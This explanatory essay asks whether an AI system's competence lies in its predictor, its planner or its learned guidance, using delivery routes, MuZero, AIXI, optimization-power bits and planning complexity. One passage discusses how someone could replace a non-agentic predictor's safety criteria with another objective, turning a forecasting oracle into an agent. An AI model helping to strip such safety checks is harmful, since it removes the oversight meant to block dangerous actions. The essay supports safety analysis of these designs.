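# Where competence comes from in AI systems that combine a predictor with a planner

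## What are the parts of a predictor-plus-planner system, and why ask which part does the work?

A predictor-plus-planner system forecasts the results of several possible actions and takes the one with the best forecast. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) describes a simple example, an agent that simulates a fixed number of steps for each candidate action, taking the action in the first step and doing nothing afterward. The agent discards any candidate whose forecast breaks a safety condition at any step. It scores the rest by predicted goal value, plus a bonus if the forecast fully meets the goal, and picks the candidate with the highest score. If no candidate passes the safety check, the agent defers.

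When such a system performs well, its competence may come from the forecasts, from the search through the candidates, or from the learned guidance that many systems use to choose which candidates to forecast. The source matters for safety because some researchers propose building very capable forecasting systems on the ground that a system that only forecasts has no goals. If the competence comes from the forecasts, a little extra code might turn a forecasting system into an agent with whatever goal the programmer chooses, but doing so would take much more if much of the competence comes from the guidance.

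### The parts of a route planner

A delivery van leaves its depot with ten parcels for ten addresses. Somebody has to choose one of the 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders for the stops.

The *predictor* gives the probable outcomes of a stated situation or action. Here it takes an order of stops and a departure time and returns the likely driving times and the chance of a jam on the ring road. A predictor that simulates an environment step by step (here, each leg starts where and when the last one ended) is also called a *world model*. The *objective* is the function that scores outcomes, such as minutes on the road or parcels delivered before noon. The *planner* generates candidate orders, compares their predicted outcomes and selects one. The planner and objective sit in a *wrapper*, the program built around a predictor to make it act. For a language model, a network trained to predict text,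 the usual wrapper is a *scaffold* that supplies prompts, tools, memory and retries.

The selection rule fits on one line:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in A} \; \mathbb{E}[U(o) \mid a] = \arg\max_{a \in A} \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

$A$ is the set of actions under consideration, and $o$ is an outcome. The predictor supplies $P(o \mid a)$, the probability of each outcome given an action $a$ in $A$, and the planner finds the action that maximizes the expected value of the objective $U$.

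Suppose the van has one urgent delivery and two possible routes. The motorway takes 60 minutes on four days out of five and 110 on the fifth, an average of 70. The back roads take 75 minutes every day. If the objective is to minimise the average time, the planner picks the motorway. If the objective is to arrive within 90 minutes, the motorway scores 0.8 and the back roads score 1, so the planner picks the back roads. The predictor gives the same forecasts in both cases. It is *goal-neutral*, which means that it serves any objective equally well and no particular objective has shaped it. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the example of a drone that can carry a pizza or a bomb depending on its goal.

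"Given $a$" must mean "if the van does $a$", not "on the days when vans did $a$". If the drivers in the records took the mountain road only in good weather, a predictor that learns the second meaning will forecast clear skies for any van that takes it. *Outcome-Aware Agents* includes a fix, called a "do-wrapper", for predictors that treat actions as just another input. The wrapper forecasts the next moment with no action, overwrites the variables that the action sets, and continues the simulation from there. Writing it requires knowing only which variables each action sets. The fix is exact in that paper's environments because an action there directly changes only the next state and affects everything else through the ordinary dynamics.

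With ten stops, the planner could try every order. There are about 3.6 million, which would take less than four seconds at a million forecasts a second. With twenty stops, there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, and trying them all at the same speed would take about 77,000 years.

Guidance makes the larger problem manageable. The *proposal distribution* sets how likely each candidate is to be evaluated. For the van, it might favour orders in which each stop is near the previous one, or it might come from a network trained on experienced drivers' routes. Such a network is a learned *policy*, a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each situation. The *value estimate* is a learned guess at how well things will turn out from a given situation, and it lets the search stop early. Once the planner has fixed the first four stops, an estimate for the remaining six lets it drop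 a bad beginning without forecasting all 720 ways to finish the route.

Practical route planning depends on shortcuts of this kind, though the estimate need not be learned. *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* points out that Google Maps does not check every possible route. The essay suggests starting with A* search, a standard method that always extends the partial route with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated cost still to go. Weighted A*, a faster variant, gives the estimate more weight and guarantees only a route whose cost is within a known factor of the best one. The chosen route then depends partly on the estimate, even if the planner has the exact cost of every route it examines.

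MuZero, a game-playing system from the AI company DeepMind, has all of these parts, and *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) describes how they fit together. A learned model predicts the next internal state and the reward for each imagined move. Another learned function gives a policy and a value for each imagined state, and these guide a tree search. The search picks the move, and its results also become training targets for the policy. MuZero therefore does both *decision-time search*, which compares candidates at the moment of choice, and *amortized planning*, which does the heavy computation during training so that the trained network can then give a good action directly. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* explains that collecting solved cases and fitting a network to them takes a lot of computation, but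 each new answer afterwards takes very little, so the initial computation is amortized, or spread over many uses.

### Two kinds of question

A *predictive query* has the form "what happens if I do this?" For example, the van's driver might ask how long the round will take in a given order. A *prescriptive query* has the form "what should I do to achieve this?" The driver might ask which order gets the van home soonest.

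Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work, illustrates the two with paperclips as the goal. One question is how many paperclips a given policy would produce, and the other is how to find a policy that would produce many. The entry argues that both are questions of fact, since neither requires a view on whether paperclips are worth having. That seems right, since which round is shortest depends on the roads and not on whether anybody wants to drive it.

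Two factual questions can still require very different amounts of computation. Estimating how long one delivery order takes requires a single forecast, while finding the best order requires a forecast for every possible order or a way to avoid making most of them. Holden Karnofsky's sketch of a "tool AI" turns predictions into a recommendation by looping over all possible actions, which is practical for ten parcels but not for twenty.

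### From a forecaster to an agent for any objective

Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, argues that a good forecaster needs little added to become an agent. He is defending the orthogonality thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. His argument starts with an *oracle*, an AI system that only answers questions, and assumes it is superintelligent and accurate about the consequences of decisions. If a human-level AI with some goal G is attached to the oracle, it can ask what each of its options would lead to and take the one that does best by G. The pair then amounts to a superintelligent agent with goal G, and the construction doesn't depend on what G is.

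In Armstrong's version, the AI attached to the oracle is human-level, so it asks about the options a human-level mind would come up with. An oracle could forecast the effects of any drug perfectly and still be of little use to someone who never asks about the right molecule. A stronger version replaces the human-level AI with a short search program. This works given unlimited computing power, and the standard illustration is AIXI, a theoretical agent that pairs ideal prediction with exhaustive planning. Whether it works with limited computing power is less clear.

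Arbital's statement of the thesis is compatible with this. In its strong form, the thesis is that an agent faces no difficulty beyond that of working out which policies lead to high scores. This leaves open how hard that question is for a particular objective and budget.

This arrangement already appears in proposed designs. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes "Scientist AI", a system that models the world and answers questions about it without acting as an agent. In the version that *AI Safety* (2026) describes, an agentic scaffold might propose deploying a software patch, and a non-agentic predictor estimates the likely benefits and harms. Explicit safety criteria then determine whether the action goes ahead, waits for human approval or is replaced by a safer one. The designers try to keep the predictor free of goals by giving it no reward during training for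 any influence its forecasts have on the world. Someone with access to the system could still replace the safety criteria with another objective, and how well the altered system pursued that objective would depend on how much of the competence was in the predictor.

*Orthogonality is expensive* gives reasons to expect the parts to be less interchangeable than Armstrong's argument suggests. World model, planner and reward function (the essay's term for the objective) can be swapped freely only in a system that keeps them fully separate. Such systems need a lot of computation because they plan from scratch at every step. Designers therefore amortize the planning into policies and value functions, and a policy learned for one reward may be very bad for another. The predictor can also become specialized to one reward. Hamrick and colleagues note that MuZero's model of how a game unfolds is trained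 only to predict rewards, values and policies. It never has to predict what the player will see, so its training doesn't require it to keep information that matters only to some other objective.

The essay distinguishes orthogonality in design, meaning that someone could build a general AI for any goal, from orthogonality at runtime, meaning that a finished system could switch between goals. It disputes only the second. One reader comments that the thesis was only ever about the first, which is a fair defence of the thesis. But the worry about oracles depends on something close to the second, since it concerns a finished system that becomes competent at a new objective without retraining. Another reader suggests that large models trained on broad data have a limited form of runtime orthogonality, because they can pursue any goal that is plausible under their training data, which covers roughly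 the goals people have. If so, the guidance in a language model could be far from goal-neutral and still serve most of the objectives that anyone would want to give the system.

Guidance that somebody has paid for in advance need not belong to one objective, and road maps show it both ways. Contraction hierarchies are a technique that prepares a map with shortcuts so that later route queries run fast. Dibbelt, Strasser and Wagner (2014), in *Customizable Contraction Hierarchies*, name its central restriction: the preparation requires the metric, the cost attached to each stretch of road, so a substantially different metric means preparing the map again. (A metric mixes two of the parts above. That the driver cares about time and not distance is objective, while how long each road takes in today's traffic is forecast.)

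Their alternative splits the preparation in two. The program first ranks the junctions, giving the highest ranks to small sets of junctions whose removal would cut the map into pieces, then doing the same within each piece. It adds shortcuts to match the ranking, and a query afterwards only has to search upwards in rank from the start and from the destination. None of this involves the metric, because a route from one piece of the map to another has to pass through the cut whatever the driver wants. Bläsius, Buchhold and colleagues (2025), in *Customizable Contraction Hierarchies*, a later survey under the same title, timed each stage on the road network of Europe:

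| Stage | Depends on the metric? | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking junctions and adding shortcuts | No | about 361 seconds |
| Fitting the shortcuts to a metric | Yes | 1.25 seconds on 16 threads, 10.8 on one |
| Finding the length of the best route | Yes | under 0.2 milliseconds |

A query visits about 1,000 junctions on average, in a network with on the order of ten million. So nearly all of the preparation doesn't depend on the goal, and switching to a new objective takes a few seconds. According to *Nearest-Neighbor Queries in Customizable Contraction Hierarchies and Applications* (2021), the technique is in industrial use. It assumes that a route can be scored by adding up a number for each road, which rules out an objective like "arrive while the customer is at home". It also relies on road networks having narrow cuts. It is much harder to say whether the problems that matter for AI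 agents have any comparable structure.

### Three meanings of "the competence resides in this part"

People who disagree about where a system's competence comes from may be using different tests. One test is whether performance falls when a part is removed. Another is whether performance rises when the part is improved. A third is which part does most of the narrowing from all possible actions to the chosen one.

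In the earlier example, a van has ten parcels to deliver. Each morning, a network trained on past drivers' routes proposes 100 orders in which to deliver them, the predictor forecasts the driving time for each, and the planner picks the one with the shortest forecast time. The round takes 240 minutes. The figures in this example are invented but plausible for a real depot.

| Part | Effect of removing it | Effect of improving it | Narrowing |
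|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor | With straight-line distances instead, 35 minutes longer | With the best possible dawn forecast, 2 minutes shorter | 100 orders to 1, jointly with the planner |
| Planner | With the network's first proposal every time, 10 minutes longer | With a fresh plan after every stop, 15 minutes shorter | 100 orders to 1, jointly with the predictor |
| Proposal distribution | With all 3,628,800 orders tried, no longer on the road and four seconds more computing | No change, since the best order is nearly always among the 100 | 3,628,800 orders to 100 |

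Which part the competence comes from depends on how we test for it. Removing the predictor lowers performance the most, while improving the planner raises it the most. If we instead measure how much each part narrows the field of candidates, the proposal distribution contributes the most. It cuts the field by a factor of about 36,000, while the predictor and planner together cut it by a factor of 100.

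The removal test is useful for deciding which component to keep from people who might misuse it, and the improvement test for predicting which research will make agents more capable. The narrowing test matters most for the argument about swapping objectives. If a component has already ruled out nearly every option based on what past drivers were trying to do, it may have ruled out the ones a new objective needs.

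The result of the removal test also depends on what replaces the missing part. In the table, the planner makes up for the lost proposals by trying every order. If it had time to try only 100 random orders, the round might take an hour and a half longer, and we would conclude from the same test that the competence comes from the proposal distribution. With twenty parcels, there are too many orders to try them all, so the planner can only fall back on a small sample.

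## How can the contribution of search be measured?

Narrowing is measured in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining options. Cutting the delivery van's 3,628,800 possible orders to 100 takes 15.15 bits, and picking one of those 100 takes another 6.64. Successive reduction factors multiply, so their bits add, giving 21.79 bits for the whole choice.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) applies this idea to any process that ranks outcomes from worse to better. The optimization power behind an outcome $x$ is

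$$\mathrm{OP}(x) = -\log_2 P(\text{an outcome that ranks at least as high as } x)$$

Here $P$ is a baseline that gives the probability of each outcome if nothing were optimizing. The simplest baseline makes all outcomes equally likely. A process that achieves the second best of eight outcomes then scores $-\log_2(2/8) = 2$ bits. The score depends only on the result, so a lucky guess scores the same as a month of calculation that reaches the same outcome.

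### A lock with a 20-bit code

A lock with 20 switches, each up or down, has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 settings. If only one setting opens it, opening the lock takes 20 bits of optimization relative to a baseline of random settings. The number of trials needed depends on what a failed trial reveals. *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (Doerr, 2018) surveys the lowest achievable average number of trials for several kinds of feedback.

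| What a failed trial reveals | Average trials for 20 switches |
|---|---|
| Only that it failed | 524,288.5 |
| How many switches are right before the first wrong one | about 11 |
| Which switches are right | just under 2 |

Suppose a lock has 20 switches and only one of their 1,048,576 settings opens it. If a failed trial reveals only that it failed, no method is faster on average than trying settings in any order without repeats, which takes an average of (1,048,576 + 1)/2 trials. If the lock shows how many switches are right before the first wrong one, the searcher keeps those, flips the next and tries again. About ten switches start out wrong, and each adds one trial. If the lock shows which switches are right, the searcher flips all the others and opens it on the second trial.

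One reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that his measure leaves out the number of trials. In the discussion thread *How to measure optimisation power*, another reader replied that the measure already accounts implicitly for resources such as computing time. That defence is reasonable for a whole agent in the world, because an agent that calculates for too long will end up with a worse outcome. It doesn't help much with the parts of an agent, so to judge a planner we need to know both how many bits it gained and how many trials it used.

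### The limit on adaptive search

There is a general limit on how many bits a given number of trials can buy. Suppose each trial has $m$ possible answers, and the searcher may choose each trial in the light of earlier answers. After one trial there are $m$ possible records of what happened, after two there are at most $m^2$, and after $n$ there are at most $m^n$. If two codes produce the same record, the searcher makes the same final choice for both, and that choice can be right for only one of them. So $n$ trials can separate at most $m^n$ candidates, and singling out one candidate among $N$ takes at least

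$$n \ge \log_m N = \frac{\log_2 N}{\log_2 m}$$

Choosing trials at random doesn't get round the limit, because a randomized search is just a random pick from the non-random ones.

With yes-or-no answers, the limit for the lock is 20 trials, which a searcher could reach by asking about each switch in turn. The lock that reveals only success or failure also gives yes-or-no answers, but it takes about 26,000 times as many trials because nearly every answer is the "no" that the searcher expected. The first trial yields about 0.00002 bits of information on average. Doerr notes that the limit in general works best when all $m$ answers are equally likely.

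Each trial a planner makes is a forecast from the predictor. A planner can therefore search much faster with a predictor that returns a graded score than with one that returns only pass or fail, as long as the scores of bad plans give some indication of where the good ones are. The limit counts only forecasts and excludes the computation between them, which for some problems is greater than the computation used by the forecasts themselves.

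### Drawing n samples and keeping the best

Many systems draw $n$ candidates from the proposal distribution, score them all and keep the best, without using earlier forecasts to choose later candidates. Two formulas describe the effect, one for the rank of the result and one for the change in the distribution of results.

A candidate's rank can be measured by $s$, the share of the proposal distribution that scores at least as high as the candidate does. Its optimization power is $-\ln s$, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If there are no ties, $s$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 for a random draw, so the draw's optimization power has an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 nat.

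The best of $n$ draws corresponds to the last of $n$ such alarms. The first of them rings after $1/n$ minutes on average. With $n-1$ alarms left, the next takes another $1/(n-1)$ minutes, and so on until the last one, which takes a full minute more. The expected gain in rank is the sum of these waits, known as the harmonic number:

$$H_n = 1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{n} \approx \ln n + 0.577$$

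For $n = 1{,}000$ this is 7.49 nats, or 10.8 bits.

The second formula uses the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. Here it is the average, over the selected candidates, of the logarithm of how many times more likely selection has made them. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, start from the share of the distribution that a candidate beats, $u = 1 - s$. The best of $n$ draws lies below a given $u$ only if all $n$ do, which has probability $u^n$. Selection therefore multiplies the probability density at $u$ by $n u^{n-1}$. For the best of $n$ draws, the average of $\ln u$ is $-1/n$, which gives

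$$D = \mathbb{E}[\ln(n u^{n-1})] = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For $n = 1{,}000$ this is 5.91 nats, or 8.5 bits.

The two results differ by 2.3 bits because the rank formula includes luck. With $n = 1$ there is no selection, so the shift in distribution is zero, but the expected rank gain is still 1 nat, or 1.44 bits. Luck also counts when the best of 1,000 draws happens to be a one-in-a-million result. The rank formula gives 19.9 bits, but drawing 1,000 candidates made that result only 999 times more likely, which is just under 10 bits. The rank formula measures how rare a result this good is, while the divergence measures how much selection changes the distribution of results. The divergence is therefore the safer figure for dividing credit between the proposals and the search.

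Beirami and colleagues show that the divergence formula, which researchers had often treated as exact, is only an upper bound. The bound is close when the same output rarely turns up twice. Their counterexample is a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, where 1 is the better output. After a handful of draws, the best is almost certainly a 1, so further draws change almost nothing. The true divergence never exceeds 1 bit, while the formula gives 8.5 bits at 1,000 draws and keeps growing.

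Even without ties, returns diminish quickly. Once $n$ is large, each doubling of the number of samples adds about one bit, so going from a thousand samples to a million adds only ten. A related result applies to importance sampling, which estimates an average under one distribution using samples from another. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, proved that under fairly general conditions an accurate estimate takes about $e^D$ samples, where $D$ is the divergence between the two distributions in nats. This figure is only a rough guide. In the precise version that *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) restates, one of the two terms in the guaranteed error falls to 10% only at 10,000 times $e^D$ samples, though a particular problem may need far fewer. Either way, the number of samples needed grows exponentially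 with the number of bits.

### Dividing 300 bits between proposals and search

Suppose a plan consists of 300 yes-or-no decisions and only one combination works. A plan chosen uniformly at random works with probability 2⁻³⁰⁰. A learned policy that gets each decision right 97.7% of the time, independently of the others, produces the working plan with probability of about 2⁻¹⁰. The proposals have then supplied

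$$\log_2 \frac{2^{-10}}{2^{-300}} = 290 \text{ bits}$$

and the search has to supply the other 10. If the predictor can recognise the working plan, this takes 1,024 draws on average, and 1,000 draws succeed 62% of the time.

| Accuracy per decision | Bits from proposals | Bits from search | Average draws needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 0 | 300 | 2 × 10⁹⁰ |
| 95% | 278 | 22 | 4.8 million |
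| 97.7% | 290 | 10 | 1,024 |
| 99% | 296 | 4 | 20 |

The search supplies only about 3% of the bits in the 97.7% case, but without it the system would succeed once in 1,024 attempts. The table also shows that small changes in the policy can greatly change how much search is needed. If the best plan for a new objective has probability 2⁻⁶⁰ under the same policy, the planner will need about 10¹⁸ draws to find it.

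These figures assume that the predictor can only pass or fail a complete plan. If it also gave the number of correct decisions before the first mistake, the problem would be the same as the lock problem, but with 300 switches. A search with no learned guidance would then find the plan in about 151 trials and supply all 300 bits itself. A large contribution from the proposals in one system may therefore be due only to poor feedback, and doesn't show that the task requires good proposals.

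Montañez (2016), in *The Famine of Forte*, uses the term *active information* for the bits that a search strategy gains over uniform sampling, and proves that for a fixed problem, at most a fraction 2⁻ᵇ of all possible strategies gain $b$ bits or more. No more than one proposal distribution in 2²⁹⁰ would do as well as the policy in the example, so the policy can't plausibly be good by accident. Its advantage has to come from information about the target, for instance in the training data. Montañez also bounds the chance of success in terms of the amount of such information. If the working plan is equally likely to be any of the 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a policy that always finds it on the first attempt needs data containing at least 299 bits of information about that plan.

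In practice, nobody can compute these probabilities directly for a large network, but one can estimate them by running the system many times and counting the successes. *Assessing, testing and estimating the amount of fine-tuning by means of active information* (Díaz-Pachón and Hössjer, 2022) develops estimators and statistical tests based on repeated independent runs. Experiments that draw thousands of answers from a language model and check whether any is right rely on the same idea.

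### The choice of baseline

The figure of 290 bits depends on the baseline. A network trained on experienced drivers' routes contributes 15.15 bits if the baseline for the delivery van is every possible order, but roughly nothing if the baseline is the orders an experienced driver would consider. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about how people judge AI. They take human ability as the baseline, so they give an AI little credit for a solution that seems obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee would find it very hard.

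One reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 review of proposed measures, objected strongly that the whole problem is finding the right default distribution, or baseline. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and the measure can reflect this only if the baseline does. The reader also imagined one button that brings about the best possible world and another that delivers a taco. Both are equally easy to press, yet the first scores vastly more bits. This is true if the baseline is all possible worlds, but if it is a random press of one of the two buttons, the better button scores 1 bit, which seems about right.

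The choice of baseline is less of a problem when measuring the parts of an AI system. The search's 10 bits are measured against the proposal distribution, so they stay the same whatever baseline is used for the whole system, and only the proposals' contribution changes. It therefore makes sense to report the search's contribution in bits, but not as a percentage of the total, because the total depends on the baseline.

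### Bits, usefulness and danger

Optimization power depends only on how outcomes are ranked, so finding the fastest of 3,628,800 delivery orders would score 21.79 bits even if their times were all within a minute of each other. It also doesn't measure danger, since opening a 20-bit lock takes the same optimization whether the lock is on a bicycle shed or a store of explosives.

An obvious improvement would be to account for how much better one outcome is than another. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries this by calculating what share of the default expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, with utility measured upwards from the worst outcome. Utility here is a numerical score for outcomes, like the objective $U$. However, adding a bad enough outcome to the list, even one that can never happen, can make the measure as small as you like. The review also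 considers an approach that turns utilities into probabilities. Under this approach, the extra bits one action has over another equal its extra expected utility, so doubling all the utilities doubles the bits, although the preferences are the same.

There is an impossibility result behind these failures. Suppose that a measure of how far an action improves on the default has the following properties:

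- It changes continuously, and rescaling the utilities or adding a constant to them makes no difference.
- It is zero when expected utility stays the same, and it rises whenever expected utility rises.
- An action that mixes two others at random scores the average of their scores, weighted by the odds.

The last property means that the measure is an average of some score over outcomes. Because the measure rises with expected utility, the average score must rank all gambles in the same order as expected utility does. A standard theorem of decision theory then implies that the score is the utility function, up to a choice of scale and zero point. A measure with all these properties is therefore just expected utility, possibly rescaled, and any measure that adds something new must lack at least one of them. One candidate drops the averaging rule and scores an action by the smallest change to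 the default distribution, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, that would do at least as well as the action. Yudkowsky's measure keeps the averaging rule but does not always rise with expected utility, so an action can score more bits than another and still be worse on average.

The measurement also depends on whether plans are ranked by the predictor's scores or by how well they actually work. *Optimization happens inside the mind, not in the world* points out that a planner searches its own model, and a deep search may find a plan that works only in the model. The 10 bits in the example are real only if the predictor is right about which plan works. Suppose instead that it always recognises the working plan but also passes 1% of the others. Only about 9% of the plans it passes are then copies of the working one. A planner that picks at random from the plans that pass gains 6.5 bits, whether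 it draws a thousand candidates or a million. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% would raise the success rate to 49%.

### Dividing credit between parts

In that last example, it is hard to say whether the 6.5 bits come from the planner or the predictor. The predictor's forecasts can affect the choice only if the planner draws more than one candidate, and drawing even a thousand candidates doesn't help if the forecasts are pure noise.

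Suppose a lock has 20 two-position switches and opens at only one setting. One part of a system holds a random list of 20 switch positions, and another holds a list of which positions to flip to get the code. Either list alone leaves all 1,048,576 settings equally likely, so it provides 0 bits of information about the code. With both lists, the system can open the lock on the first attempt. Whichever list we add second seems to contribute all 20 bits. Crediting each list with 10 bits is a convention, since no experiment on the lock would favour that division over another.

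How much we credit to search depends partly on the period over which we count. Yudkowsky observes that programmers built IBM's chess computer Deep Blue once, while the machine had to optimize each game separately. The period also matters for learned proposals, because earlier searches may have produced them. For example, some of the bits that MuZero's proposals supply come from searches it ran in training. Switching off search in the finished system therefore measures only what search adds when the system makes a choice.

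## How far does a perfect predictor get with a simple planner?

One way to find out how much a predictor contributes to competence is to make it as good as possible and pair it with a simple planner. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, did this in theory with AIXI, an agent that combines two older theories. Solomonoff's theory of induction predicts a sequence whose source is unknown, and sequential decision theory picks the best actions once the probabilities are known.

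At each step the agent takes an action and then receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. To choose its next action, it looks $m$ steps further ahead:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a_0} \sum_{e_0} \max_{a_1} \sum_{e_1} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} R(h) \sum_{q \in Q(h)} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here $a_0$ is the next action, $e_0$ is the percept that follows it, and so on up to $a_m$ and $e_m$. The history $h$ is everything the agent has done and perceived so far, followed by these imagined actions and percepts.

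- The last sum is the predictor. Each $q$ is a program that might be running the agent's world. The set $Q(h)$ contains only the programs that output exactly the percepts in $h$, past and imagined, when a universal computer runs them with the actions in $h$ as input. A program of $\ell(q)$ bits has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so each extra bit of length halves it.
- $R(h)$ is the objective, the total reward from now until $m$ steps later.
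- The alternating $\max$ and $\sum$ are the planner. Each $\sum$ averages over what the agent might see next, and each $\max$ picks the best action given what it will have seen by then.

Nobody can run this predictor, because there is no general way to tell whether a program that is still running will ever produce the matching output. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter therefore calls AIXI more a theory or definition than an algorithm. The planner's search would eventually finish if there were finitely many actions, observations and steps, but it would take a very long time.

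Suppose a simple planner has a perfect predictor and searches every branch. With 4 possible actions and 4 possible observations, each step multiplies the number of branches by 16. Looking 10 steps ahead means visiting 16¹⁰ branches, or about 1.1 trillion, which would take about 13 days at a million forecasts a second. Looking 20 steps ahead at the same rate would take about 38 billion years.

### Sampling the future instead of exhausting it

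Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, built MC-AIXI-CTW, a version of AIXI that runs on a workstation, by replacing both the predictor and the planner. Their predictor, context tree weighting, forecasts the next bit of experience from the most recent bits. It averages over every way of deciding how many of those bits matter, giving more weight to simpler ways. An arithmetic shortcut makes the average quick to compute.

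The planner uses Monte Carlo tree search instead of exhaustive search, simulating one possible future at a time. At each point it has reached before, it takes each action's average result so far, adds a bonus if the action has rarely been tried, and picks the action with the highest total. The predictor then samples an outcome. When a simulation reaches a new point, the planner acts at random until the horizon, then updates the averages along the path with the total reward. Promising branches therefore get most of the simulations. Given unlimited time, the averages converge on the values that exhaustive search would find.

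In noughts and crosses, MC-AIXI-CTW had 9 actions and 19,683 possible observations, so an exhaustive search over 9 steps would have about 10⁴⁷ branches, nearly all of them involving impossible positions. With only 2,500 simulations per move, it came close to optimal play against a random opponent after 500,000 steps of experience. It also approached the optimum on seven other small problems, including a three-card version of poker.

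Veness and colleagues then kept the learned predictor but replaced the planner with a simpler one, which tries each possible first action, continues with random actions, and picks the first action with the best average result. Both planners ran the same number of simulations. With the simpler planner, the average reward per step fell by 0.05 or less on seven of the eight problems. On the eighth, Extended Tiger, it fell from 3.97 to −0.97.

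In Extended Tiger, the agent sits facing two doors. One hides gold, with a reward of 30, and the other hides a tiger, with a penalty of 100. Listening has a penalty of 1 and indicates the right door 85% of the time, but the agent can listen only while seated and must stand up before opening a door. The simple planner evaluates each action as if all later actions were random. Opening a random door loses 35 on average, however much the agent has listened, so the planner always rates standing up as a mistake. In the ordinary version of the problem, the agent doesn't have to stand up, so opening the correct door can be the first step of a plan, and the simple planner scored 1.11 against 1.12.

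A simple planner can thus do well when an action's value shows up soon or doesn't depend on good play afterwards. Veness and colleagues attribute the small differences to their modest test problems, where learning an accurate model mattered more than planning several steps ahead. They also tried a version of Pacman with about 10⁶⁰ states, in which the agent sees only its immediate surroundings. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase ghosts after eating a power pill. Its score improved with both more experience and more simulations. This is still far from a general agent, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes algorithms of this family as still impractical.

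### Checking a plan and finding one

Complexity theory gives a more general account of the gap. In this theory, a method is fast if the work it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is in the class NP if there is a fast method for checking a proposed solution. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for solving every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no fast method exists for solving NP-complete problems, but nobody has proved this.

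| Setting | Forecasting the result of a given choice | Finding a good enough choice |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic world, plans of bounded length | Tractable | NP-complete |
| Uncertain world, plans of bounded length | PP-complete | NP^PP-complete |
| Bayesian network | PP-complete | NP^PP-complete |
| Bayesian network without loops | Tractable | NP-complete |

The first row comes from *All PSPACE-complete Planning Problems are Equal* (Bäckström and Jonsson, 2011). If each step is tractable to simulate, so is a whole plan, because simulating a plan means simulating its steps in order. The bound on length matters because some puzzles have only very long solutions. The Tower of Hanoi with $n$ discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so writing the plan down soon becomes impossible as discs are added. Without the bound, planning belongs to a class called PSPACE, which is probably harder.

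Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (1998), in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, proved the second row, and illustrate their setting with a sandcastle. Digging a moat works half the time. Building the castle works half the time with a moat and a quarter of the time without, and a failed attempt destroys the moat half the time. Their three-step example, dig, dig, build, succeeds with probability

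$$0.75 \times 0.5 + 0.25 \times 0.25 = 0.4375$$

Checking all eight three-step plans reveals a better one, which is to ignore the moat and build three times. This succeeds with probability 1 − 0.75³, or about 58%. Each forecast takes only a line or two of arithmetic, but there are about a billion thirty-step plans to check.

In large, uncertain worlds, even an exact forecast is hard. PP is the class of problems that come down to whether more than half of all possible cases have some property, and it contains all of NP. An exact forecast in an uncertain world can therefore be at least as hard as planning in a deterministic one. The difficulty lies in close calls, since the margin over one half may be exponentially small, as *Motivating explanations in Bayesian networks using MAP-independence* (2022) explains. A planner that only needs a plan's chance of success to within a percentage point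 can simulate the plan about 10,000 times and count the successes, however large the world is. But NP^PP problems are those one could solve by guessing an answer and then checking it with a PP computation, and sampling doesn't help find the right guess.

The difference between predicting and choosing is clearest in the last two rows. A Bayesian network is a set of variables in which each depends directly on only a few others. The MAP problem is to find the most probable setting of some variables given evidence about others, while averaging over the rest. Planning is similar, because the planner chooses actions while averaging over chance outcomes. Park and Darwiche (2011), in *Complexity Results and Approximation Strategies for MAP Explanations*, showed that if the network has no loops, computing a probability is easy but MAP remains NP-complete. So even with an exact, fast predictor, the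 planner can still face a hard problem.

This result is stronger than the one for the 20-switch lock, where the searcher could only try settings and see whether the lock opened. Here the planner can inspect the whole network, including every dependency and probability, but no known fast method works in every case.

Worst-case results rule out a method that solves every instance quickly (assuming the standard conjectures), but they don't show how hard the instances people actually meet are. Bäckström and Jonsson point out that most of the standard test problems for planners are easier than the worst case, and that many planners do well on them. Park and Darwiche got accurate MAP estimates in many cases from approximate methods, even on networks too complex for computing exact probabilities. The worst-case results also describe how difficulty grows with problem size, so they don't directly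 settle how hard any single puzzle of fixed size is.

### Rubik's Cube

Rubik's Cube has a perfect predictor, since a few lines of code give the exact result of any turn. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions, and the methods people memorise typically take more than forty moves. Korf (1997), in *Finding Optimal Solutions to Rubik's Cube Using Pattern Databases*, reported what he believed were the first shortest-possible solutions to randomly scrambled cubes. Of his ten cubes, one needed 16 moves, three needed 17 and six needed 18.

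His program looks for a solution of at most one move, then of at most two, and so on. It drops a line of play as soon as the moves made so far plus an estimate of the moves remaining exceed the current limit. The estimate must never exceed the true number of moves remaining, or the program could miss the shortest solution. As long as it meets that condition, a higher estimate lets the program drop more lines.

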